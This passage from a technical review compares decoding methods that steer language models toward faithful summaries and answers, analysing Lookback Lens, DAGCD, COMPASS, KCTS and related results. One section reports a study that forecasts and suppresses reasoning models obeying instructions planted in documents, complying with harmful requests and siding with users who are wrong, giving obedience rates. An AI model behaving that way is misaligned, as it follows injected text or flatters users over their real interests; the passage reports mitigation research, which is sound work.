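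The paper's headline figure of 9.6% for XSum is a difference in percentage points. Out of 1,000 summaries for each method, unsupported summaries fell from 510 to 414, a reduction of 18.8%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. All the scores come from single runs, which matters more for the smaller differences in the table.

On Natural Questions, Lookback Lens gained 3.0 points over greedy decoding, or about 80 more correct answers. But every other guide also beat greedy decoding, including the hidden-state guides, whose detection scores on this kind of transfer were not far above guessing. The four weaker guides averaged 73.3%, less than a point below Lookback Lens. Most of the gain may therefore come from something all the guided runs share, such as sampling. Longer answers could also help, because they are more likely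 to contain the accepted words, but Chuang and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

On MT-Bench, faithfulness rose by 0.19 points over 50 conversations. If the ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of each average is 0.28, so this result is weak evidence. The quality rating did not change, so there is no sign that the method makes conversation worse.

### A text guide did as well

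Vectara's text-based entailment model matched Lookback Lens on XSum to within four summaries in 1,000, but it was trained on about 700 times as many labelled examples. When Chuang and colleagues trained an entailment model on the same 1,000 summaries as Lookback Lens, only 44.1% of the summaries it guided passed, fewer than with greedy decoding.

In this experiment, attention has the advantage that a classifier can learn a useful signal from few examples and apply it to a new collection of articles. The results don't suggest that choosing chunks by attention gives better summaries than choosing them by text. Vectara's model has only 86 million parameters, and a larger text-based judge might well do better.

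Longer chunks favoured the text guide, as the results for three chunk lengths show:

| Guide | XSum, 4 tokens | XSum, 8 | XSum, 16 | Questions, 4 tokens | Questions, 8 | Questions, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 53.2% | 58.6% | 57.7% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Vectara's entailment model | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Hidden states (three layers) | 47–49% | 48–49% | 47–51% | 73–75% | 73–74% | 73–74% |

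With 16-token chunks, Vectara's model scored 4.4 points higher than Lookback Lens on XSum, about twice the standard error. A longer chunk is more likely to contain a complete claim, which an entailment model needs.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that the improvements are consistent enough to reduce the need to tune the chunk length. That is reasonable for questions, but on XSum more than half of the gain disappears with chunks of four tokens. This may be because Lookback Lens cannot score the last token of a chunk, which is a quarter of the text at that length. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lookback Lens got its best result on questions with chunks of four.

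### Results with a larger generator

The gain on XSum was about half as large with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. Chuang and colleagues tried a guide trained on the 13B model's own attention and one moved over from the 7B model, using the regression that matches the two models' heads:

| Guide | Trained on | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | – | 52.9% | 74.0% |
| Vectara's entailment model | Its own data | 59.6% | 74.4% |
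| Lookback ratios, 13B guide | News summaries | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Lookback ratios, 7B guide | News summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% |
| Lookback ratios, 13B guide | Questions | – | 75.6% |
| Lookback ratios, 7B guide | Questions | – | 76.4% |

On XSum, the 13B model's own guide added 5.0 points and the transferred guide added 3.2. The 3.2-point gain could be due to chance if we treat the two sets of summaries as independent samples. On questions, the transferred guide helped when it had been trained on questions, but when it had been trained on summaries, it scored 0.3 points below greedy decoding. Chuang and colleagues report no significant improvement in this case and attribute the result to the larger shift between tasks. The 13B model's own guide gained only 0.8 points under the same change of task, so moving between models is not the only difficulty.

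Vectara's model reached 59.6% on XSum, slightly more than with the smaller generator, and did not require matching attention heads. This is a practical advantage of text guides for someone who often changes generators.

The guided 7B model also beat the unguided 13B model on XSum, by 58.6% to 52.9%, but it used more computation. It generated about eight times as many tokens for each summary, while the 13B model needs only about twice the computation per token.

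### The $100m example, step by step

Chuang's thesis also gives scores for candidates from an earlier point in the Beyoncé summary. The candidates are about 16 tokens long, so this run probably used the longest chunk setting.

Three candidates for the opening had these scores:

| Content of the candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Beyoncé had the biggest year of her career | 0.99 |
| Beyoncé came first on the list | 0.97 |
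| Beyoncé earned an estimated $30m | 0.65 |

The software kept the first, and the summary continued with the average of $2.4m per city. The next choice was between the endorsement deals and the invented totals of $80m and $100m, which the guide scored very low.

The $30m candidate shows why choosing between chunks is easier than deciding whether a single chunk is supported. The article puts Taylor Swift second with $64m, so $30m can't be right for the singer in first place. A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would still have accepted it, but chunk selection didn't choose it because another candidate scored higher.

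Guidance may also have led to more copying in this example. The guided summary takes "biggest year of her career" directly from the article, and its phrase about takings per city is nearly identical to the original. The greedy summary uses more of its own wording. One example can't establish a tendency, but copying would be an easy way for a generator to stay faithful, and an attention head that copies words from the article has to attend to it.

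### How can such a weak classifier help?

Lookback Lens had an AUROC of only 66% when transferred between tasks, but the guide acts many times in each summary, so small improvements can add up. Suppose that a summary takes eight rounds and passes only if all eight chunks are supported. If the chunks are independent, a pass rate of 49.0% means that 8.5% of chunks contain an error. To reach 58.6%, the guide has to lower this to 6.5%, preventing about one error in four.

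That does not require an accurate classifier. If the eight candidates in each round are independent and the scores of supported and unsupported chunks follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of about 56% is enough. With 66%, the share of chunks with an error would fall to 3.6%, and about 75% of summaries would pass:

| AUROC | Chunks with an error | Summaries that pass |
|---|---|---|
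| 50% (random choice) | 8.5% | 49% |
| 56% | 6.5% | 59% |
| 66% | 3.6% | 75% |

The real gain was much smaller than this model predicts for 66%, probably in part because the candidates are not independent. Once a summary says "earning an estimated $", nearly every continuation will be wrong, so the guide can only choose between errors. Sampled chunks may also contain more errors than greedy text, in which case the guide has to offset those extra errors before it can improve on greedy decoding.

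The classifier may also be worse at ranking candidates for the same prefix than at ranking passages from different summaries. Results for classifiers based on hidden states support this possibility. In the *AggTruth* retest, they detected unsupported passages in XSum summaries about as well as classifiers based on lookback ratios. When the 2024 experiment used both types to guide decoding, pass rates were about 48% with hidden states and 58.6% with lookback ratios. The two studies used different prompts and examples, but the contrast suggests that a classifier's detection score is a poor predictor of how well it will steer decoding.

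### Missing comparisons

Greedy decoding is not an ideal baseline for guided decoding, which both samples chunks and selects among them. A run that picked one of the eight chunks at random would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of selection, but Chuang and colleagues did not include one.

Random choice would probably do worse than greedy decoding on XSum, since sampling tends to produce less faithful summaries. If the weak guides select little better than chance, random choice would score roughly 44% to 49%, and Lookback Lens would contribute at least the reported 9.6 points. On Natural Questions, the weak guides achieve most of the gain, so by the same reasoning Lookback Lens would contribute less than half of it.

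The paper also doesn't compare its method with best-of-eight on complete summaries, which would take about the same amount of generation and let an entailment model score whole sentences. The experiment therefore shows that extra samples and a good guide improve summaries, but not that selecting chunk by chunk is the best use of those samples.

Chuang and colleagues discuss FUDGE as earlier work but did not run it. All the text guides in their experiments select chunks by the same procedure as Lookback Lens, so we can't tell from the results whether token-level reweighting with a text classifier would have produced more faithful summaries.

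A later method, *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to such a test. It uses an entailment model with one billion parameters, trained to judge unfinished text. A prefix counts as supported if the article would support some sensible completion of it. During generation, the software penalises candidate tokens that make the prefix unlikely to be supported. In the paper's example, the generator would choose the name "Jeremy", which the article does not support, but the penalty changes the choice to "Nicky".

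This differs slightly from what FUDGE estimates. A prefix that could still lead to a faithful output, but usually doesn't, would pass the entailment test but get a low score from a perfect FUDGE classifier.

Training the classifier on unfinished text raised its F1 score for detecting unsupported text from 27.5 to 47.6. The test used prefixes of machine-written summaries in which people had marked the errors. In the first third of a sentence, the score rose from 4.9 to 27.0, so early errors were still hard to detect.

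Guidance from the model made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries 5.5 points more faithful. With the same guidance, a three-billion-parameter model matched the unguided larger model's faithfulness at the same speed and with half the memory. These gains can't be compared directly with the 9.6 points for Lookback Lens because the generators and faithfulness measures differ, but they show that token-level guidance with a text classifier can work for summaries.

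### Can we trust the judge?

GPT-4o labelled the guide's training data and also judged the XSum summaries, using the same instructions, so the guide could have learned to match GPT-4o's labelling habits as well as to avoid real errors. Vectara's model provides some reassurance, because it was not trained on GPT-4o's labels from this experiment, yet GPT-4o passed almost exactly as many of its summaries.

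People also checked the judge, GPT-4o, and agreed with nearly all of its verdicts on summaries. In a similar check of 50 answers to questions, at least two of the three raters rejected three of the verdicts. The raters saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. Independent judgments would have been a stronger test.

The judge's instructions also included the reference summary, which in XSum can contain facts that the generator never received, such as Beyoncé's true total. GPT-4o was supposed to judge by the article alone, but a summary that guessed such a fact might still have passed. This affects both unguided and guided summaries, so it probably changes their pass rates more than the difference between them.

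A larger problem is that the judge checked only for unsupported content. A short or vague summary has less room for such content, and one copied from the article has almost none. Chuang and colleagues left out ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with a reference summary, because it is a poor measure of faithfulness. But they used no other measure of how informative the summaries were, and they did not report how long the summaries were or how much of their text was copied from the article.

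It is important to check for copying because copying more phrases from the source can by itself improve common summary scores. Iyer and Caragea (2026) raised the probability of tokens that form a two-word sequence found in the source. Without a classifier or training, this improved ROUGE and another automatic quality score for three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Readers of a news summary may find such copying acceptable, but it would change what the 9.6-point gain means.

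No published study appears to have measured whether Lookback Lens Guided Decoding makes text more extractive. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found small increases in overlap with the source for a method that changes attention directly. The paper lists Lookback Lens as a baseline but gives no results for it.

### Later reruns

*Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the one later paper with results for the method, used the same generator. It reports 58.3% on XSum and 74.2% on Natural Questions for Lookback Lens, almost identical to the 2024 results. Its greedy scores, 49.0% and 71.2%, match the earlier ones exactly. This suggests that the researchers reused some of the original outputs or scores, so the paper is limited as an independent replication.

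Their results on CNN/Daily Mail also show how much pass rates depend on the setup. GPT-4o passed only 21.4% of the unguided LLaMA-2-7B summaries in their test, less than half the share in either the 2024 experiment or the *AggTruth* retest. Differences in prompts, sampled articles and possibly model versions can evidently affect pass rates far more than guidance does, so only rates from the same study can be safely compared.

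Wang and colleagues included a newer model, Phi-3-mini, but did not run Lookback Lens on it. Only 50.4% of Phi-3-mini's unguided summaries passed on XSum, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Wang and colleagues' own method, which edits attention using a lookback-ratio classifier, gained 10.0 points with LLaMA-2 but 1.9 with Phi-3-mini. The gain from Lookback Lens may not shrink as much, but this drop is a reason not to assume that its LLaMA-2 results carry over to other models.

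Other later papers leave Lookback Lens out of their comparisons. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, also use attention to steer answers, but compare their method with greedy decoding and two methods based on output probabilities. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) covers both XSum and CNN/Daily Mail but does not list Lookback Lens among its baselines. Published results show how Lookback Lens affects generated text only for the two LLaMA-2 models.

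## Can internal signals guide generation without sampling extra chunks?

Two kinds of method use internal signals to guide generation with a single pass per token. The first uses individual attention weights. A score computed from attention can't rank the candidates for the next token, but each weight corresponds to a particular earlier token, and if that token is in the source, the software can raise its probability directly. The second uses the score to change the calculation that produces the next distribution. The first has clearly improved short answers that appear word for word in a document, mainly for generators not yet tuned to follow instructions. There is less evidence for the second.

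### Raising the probability of source tokens

Huang and colleagues based Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding (DAGCD) on an observation about LLaMA-2-7B's wrong answers. They gave the model questions along with documents that contained the answers. When it answered wrongly, the correct first token was still among its ten most probable tokens in 66% of cases, and ranked second to fourth in 43%. A small increase in the correct token's probability would therefore often be enough for the model to choose it.

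To find the token to push, DAGCD computes an attention ratio for each head h and each document token j:

r(h, j) = weight of head h on token j / total weight of head h on the document

Unlike the lookback ratio, which gives one number per head, this ratio gives one per head for every token in the document. Dividing by the document's total also removes the effect of attention sinks elsewhere in the prompt.

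A logistic regression then learns to identify which document tokens the generator is using. Its training examples come from questions that the model answered wrongly without the document and correctly with it. Tokens in the correct answer count as used, and other document tokens as unused. The classifier's average AUROC was above 99%, even on question sets it had not trained on. This is far above Lookback Lens's 66%, but the task is much easier because the classifier only has to find the word that the generator is about to copy, in cases where copying it is correct.

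Most heads had small coefficients in this regression. Huang and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest coefficients and trained a new classifier on them. It worked better on unfamiliar question sets than the classifier that used every head. A hundred training examples from one question set were enough.

At each step of generation, the software computes the ten ratios for every document token and drops the tokens that the classifier considers unused. Each remaining token gets a score, which is the average of its ratios weighted by the heads' coefficients. Dividing by the sum of the scores gives U, a distribution over the used tokens. The adjusted value of a candidate v is

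P′(v) = P(v) + α · H · U(v)

H is the entropy of the generator's distribution divided by its maximum possible value, so it ranges from 0 (certain) to 1 (all tokens equally likely). The constant α is 2 for base models and 4 for instruction-tuned models. Only the generator's ten most probable tokens can receive the addition. The adjusted values sum to more than 1, but they don't need to be normalized because the software picks the token with the largest value.

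Suppose a question asks how many million dollars Beyoncé's concerts took per city. The article gives 2.4, and it also gives Taylor Swift's yearly earnings of 64. With two heads instead of ten, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, an H of 0.30, an α of 2 and otherwise invented numbers, one step looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability | Ratio, head 1 | Ratio, head 2 | Score | U | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
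| 100 | 0.25 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The answer changes from "100" to "2.4". If the generator had been nearly certain of "100", H would have been close to zero and the error would have survived. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason why instruction-tuned models, which are usually more certain, gain less. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven question sets:

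| Generator | Greedy decoding | DAGCD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 43.1 | 49.3 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.7 | 55.0 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.6 | 59.5 | 13.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 59.9 | 61.3 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 59.0 | 2.0 |

The paper reports relative gains of 17.67% for base models and 2.25% for instruction-tuned ones, which average 8.2 and 1.3 percentage points. The largest gains came on NQ-Swap, whose documents contain a substituted answer that may contradict what the model remembers. Mistral-7B's score on it rose from 39.8% to 69.5%. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's score fell from 71.7% to 69.2%. COIECD, a rival method that runs the generator both with and without the document, did slightly better than DAGCD on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and worse on the other five models.

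### When the right word is not in the source

All seven question sets supply documents that contain the answer. Many faithful answers need words that are not in the source, such as "yes", a total, a paraphrase or a translation. DAGCD leaves the probability of such a word unchanged but raises the probabilities of competing words from the source. If it adds 0.45 to a source word with a probability of 0.05, that word overtakes a correct word with a probability of 0.40.

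Attention can also point to the right place in a text and still suggest the wrong word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that carry over meaning. Disabling 32 token-copying heads made several models paraphrase a text instead of repeating it. If the document is in French and the answer should be in English, a meaning head may attend to the right French word, but raising that word's probability would be a mistake. DAGCD's classifier was trained on copied answers, so it probably gives more weight to the copying heads.

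A word from the source can also make a statement false. After "earning an estimated $", raising the probability of "64" would make the model more likely to generate a sentence that attributes Taylor Swift's earnings to Beyoncé.

Huang and colleagues tested DAGCD on 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Word overlap with the reference summaries rose by about half a point. FactKB, an automatic score for factual consistency, fell from 99.3% to 98.6% for LLaMA-2-7B and rose from 98.5% to 98.7% for the chat version. Both models already scored close to the maximum without DAGCD, so there was little room for improvement.

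*Context-Fidelity Boosting* adds a bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source. One version gives these tokens equal bonuses, and another divides the bonus among them according to attention and similarity of meaning. On XSum, where summaries need more rewording, Llama-3-8B scored 66.3% on FactKB with equal bonuses and 55.3% with divided ones. Equal bonuses also scored higher with the other two generators. The divided version combines two signals, so attention may not be the cause of its lower scores. But attention didn't help much on CNN/Daily Mail either, where removing it lowered FactKB only from 94.3% to 93.7%. Very large bonuses made the summaries worse.

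*CoCoLex* (2025), a method for legal writing, mixes the generator's distribution with one for copying words from the source, weighting the two by the generator's confidence. A word that is absent from the source can still be chosen when the generator is confident in it. In tests on five legal datasets, similar earlier methods improved faithfulness over short passages but did less well on long texts.

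### Changing the attention itself

Chuang and colleagues listed the extra time needed to sample eight chunks among the limitations of Lookback Lens Guided Decoding. They proposed another way to avoid this sampling, using the classifier's signal to intervene in the attention mechanism, but left it to future work. COMPASS, by Sahay and colleagues, does something close to this. Like PPLM, it changes the generator's internal calculation, but it doesn't need gradients or a second pass.

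Its basic measurement is the context reliance score. If m is the share of a head's attention that goes to the document, the score is

ln(m / (1 − m))

It is zero when the head divides its attention evenly between the document and everything else. Unlike the lookback ratio, it doesn't divide by the number of tokens, and it groups the user's question with the generated text instead of with the document.

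For each head, the software takes the mean, spread and change of this score over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens, which gives 9,216 numbers for LLaMA-2-7B. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, uses them to estimate the risk that the text is becoming unsupported. Its AUROC was between 79% and 95% on held-out answers. In each test, these answers came from the same dataset as the training data, so the figures do not measure transfer to other tasks.

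A feedback controller converts the risk into a strength ρ between 0 and 1. It is a PID controller, the type that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. If e is the amount by which the smoothed risk exceeds a threshold,

ρ = 0.8 · e + 0.2 · (sum of e so far)

With a smoothed risk of 0.70, a threshold of 0.50 and no earlier excess, ρ would be 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. A full PID controller has a third term for the speed of change, but Sahay and colleagues set its weight to zero. They also limit changes in ρ to about 22% per step, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 12 tokens.

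At the next step, COMPASS picks 16 heads in each layer of the upper half of the model and adds a bias b to their raw attention scores for every document token, before the softmax. This multiplies the odds m / (1 − m) by e^b, so the context reliance score rises by exactly b. The biases within one layer add up to ρ, so each of the 16 heads changes only slightly. At full strength, an equal split gives each head a bias of 1/16, which raises a context share of 60% to 61.5%. If one head received the whole bias, its share would reach 80%.

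*See Only When Needed* (2026), which applies a related method to models that describe images, gives a mathematical reason for changing attention this way. For a fixed KL divergence from the original attention weights, this change produces the largest increase in the expected similarity between the token and the parts of the image that receive attention. By the same reasoning, the bias in COMPASS reaches a given context share with the smallest possible KL divergence. It also keeps the relative weights within the document unchanged, so if a head is attending to the wrong singer's earnings, the bias makes it attend to them a little more.

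The choice of heads is also a problem. It depends partly on each head's importance score in the XGBoost risk predictor, and these scores have no sign. A head can score highly because more attention to the document predicts higher risk. Chuang and colleagues found many heads of this kind with the lookback ratio, and making them attend more to the document could do harm.

The bias is applied one step late, so it cannot change the token that triggered it. This delay matters less if signs of an error appear early. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in image descriptions, attention became more diffuse over the tokens leading up to an object that was not in the picture. It also found that a different correction, applied at every step, could spoil descriptions that had been correct. Using attention to decide when to intervene reduced this damage, which supports intervening only when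 the risk is high, as COMPASS does.

COMPASS lowered the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across seven combinations of generator and dataset. The smallest reduction was on XSum, with Qwen-2.5-7B. Sahay and colleagues don't report the starting rates, so a drop of 5.8 points could have removed half of all errors or a small fraction of them. Unsupported passages per 100 tokens fell by 11% to 22%, but a passage that shares three to five consecutive words with the source doesn't count as unsupported, so copying alone would lower this figure. Applying the same bias to random heads would test whether the choice of heads matters. Sahay and colleagues list this baseline but give no results for it.

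The paper calls the overhead modest and gives no timings. The method adds no forward passes, but by default it reads the attention weights at every token. In the *LEMON* timings, reading them lengthened each step by 6% to 8%.

### Reweighting with a classifier that reads text

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) pursues the same goal by reweighting tokens, without using attention, and compares its methods directly with FUDGE. It calls the general approach knowledge-constrained decoding. The simpler of its two methods, Knowledge Weighted Decoding, keeps FUDGE's rule but trains the classifier differently. The other, also called KCTS, adds a tree search that looks ahead along several continuations before committing to a token.

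Choi and colleagues label training prefixes differently from FUDGE. If a summary goes wrong at "earning an estimated $100m", FUDGE would label all its prefixes negative, while Choi and colleagues label them positive until the first unsupported token and negative from there on. They argue that FUDGE's labels train the classifier to associate harmless opening words with errors. This problem averages out with enough data, but the new labels are less noisy when data are scarce. However, a classifier trained on the new labels loses some ability to anticipate errors, because "earning an estimated $" counts as a positive example even if an invented figure usually follows.

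To get texts with a known first error, Choi and colleagues cut reference texts at a random point, had a language model finish them at a high temperature, and labelled everything after the cut as unsupported. The generator was Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with three billion parameters. It summarised CNN/Daily Mail articles and answered in conversations where each reply had to use a given passage from Wikipedia. An automatic evaluator scored the results from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how closely the replies copied the passage:

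| Method | Summaries, consistency | Summaries, fluency | Replies, groundedness | Replies, naturalness | Replies, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 86.0 | 89.9 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 37.1 |
| FUDGE | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Knowledge Weighted Decoding | 96.6 | 91.6 | 87.9 | 70.3 | 56.6 |
| KCTS | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 62.3 | 51.9 |

FUDGE improved faithfulness on both tasks, and the new labels improved it further. All three methods also copied much more in conversation. KCTS's replies were the most grounded but the least natural. Human raters saw less difference between the methods on summaries. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated the groundedness of 50 summaries at an average of 2.60 without guidance, 2.90 with FUDGE and 2.97 with KCTS. Two of the three raters co-wrote the paper.

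A summary can be wrong even when its names and phrases come from the source, as one of FUDGE's errors shows. In the article, Aston Villa goalkeeper Shay Given mocks a teammate's flowery outfit as the worst ever, but FUDGE's summary has the manager, Tim Sherwood, directing those words at Given.

These methods avoid sampling chunks but still require a lot of computation. The classifier is the generator with a small set of added weights, and it scores 50 candidates for every token. Knowledge Weighted Decoding therefore needs 50 extra passes of a three-billion-parameter model per token, compared with seven for choosing among eight chunks. KCTS runs both the generator and the classifier up to 50 times per token. Applying KCTS to only the first five tokens of a reply avoids most of this computation and still raised groundedness from 75.7 to 85.9, well over half of the full gain.

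### Forecasts from hidden states

Hidden states can be used to make a forecast much like FUDGE's. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used hidden states to predict whether the finished response would show a certain behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction planted in a document, or siding with a user who was in the wrong.

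To create training labels, they stopped responses after each sentence, had the generator finish the text at least ten times, and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. This share estimates the same P(a | prefix) as FUDGE's classifier. FUDGE uses only one outcome per prefix, which makes its labels noisier but takes far less compute. They then trained a small classifier to predict the share from one layer's hidden states at the end of the sentence. It correctly judged whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the behaviour. A classifier trained only on final answers did much worse on the reasoning that came before them. Rashid and colleagues proved the same weakness for reward models trained on complete texts.

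This method samples ten candidate sentences at each step and keeps the one with the highest or lowest forecast, so it is chunk selection with a sentence as the chunk. It is useful here as a comparison with activation steering, which needs no extra samples because it adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at every token.

Sentence selection lowered the rate at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B obeyed planted instructions from 61.6% to 28.2%, but lowered Qwen3-14B's rate only from 79.3% to 72.7%. At settings that kept most responses usable, activation steering was about as strong on the DeepSeek model, but it made the text less predictable to a language model in 9 of 12 tests, compared with 1 of 12 for sentence selection. On gpt-oss-20b, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours and broke nearly all the output for the other three. Sentence selection mostly left the required answer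 format intact, although 18% of gpt-oss-20b responses lost it when Kortukov and colleagues steered towards seeking wealth.

### Access, cost and damage

The methods need different kinds of access to the generator and carry different costs:

| Method | Access to the generator | Extra passes per token kept | Main risk to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGCD | Attention weights and output probabilities | None | Source words displace correct words that the source lacks |
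| COMPASS | Attention weights, and the ability to change raw attention scores | None | The bias disturbs heads that were working properly |
| Knowledge Weighted Decoding | Output probabilities | 50, by the classifier | More copying |
| Sentence selection by forecast | Hidden states, and the ability to continue a given text | About 9, by the generator | A poor forecast picks the wrong sentence |

Knowledge Weighted Decoding needs the least access to the model, but even that can be more than a commercial service offers. Choi and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the five most probable tokens and required a separate request for every token. Reweighting the output barely changed groundedness, which went from 94.2 to 94.1 over 100 replies. Groundedness rose to 95.2 when they also gave the service a list of tokens to favour before it generated its output.

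The two methods without extra passes save the most computing, but they alter the generator's probabilities or attention, so they can produce text that it would rarely write on its own. Sentence selection keeps only sentences that the generator sampled, which probably explains why it did so little damage. DAGCD's small gains with instruction-tuned models make the risk of producing such unlikely text harder to justify, since people mostly use these models to answer questions and write summaries.
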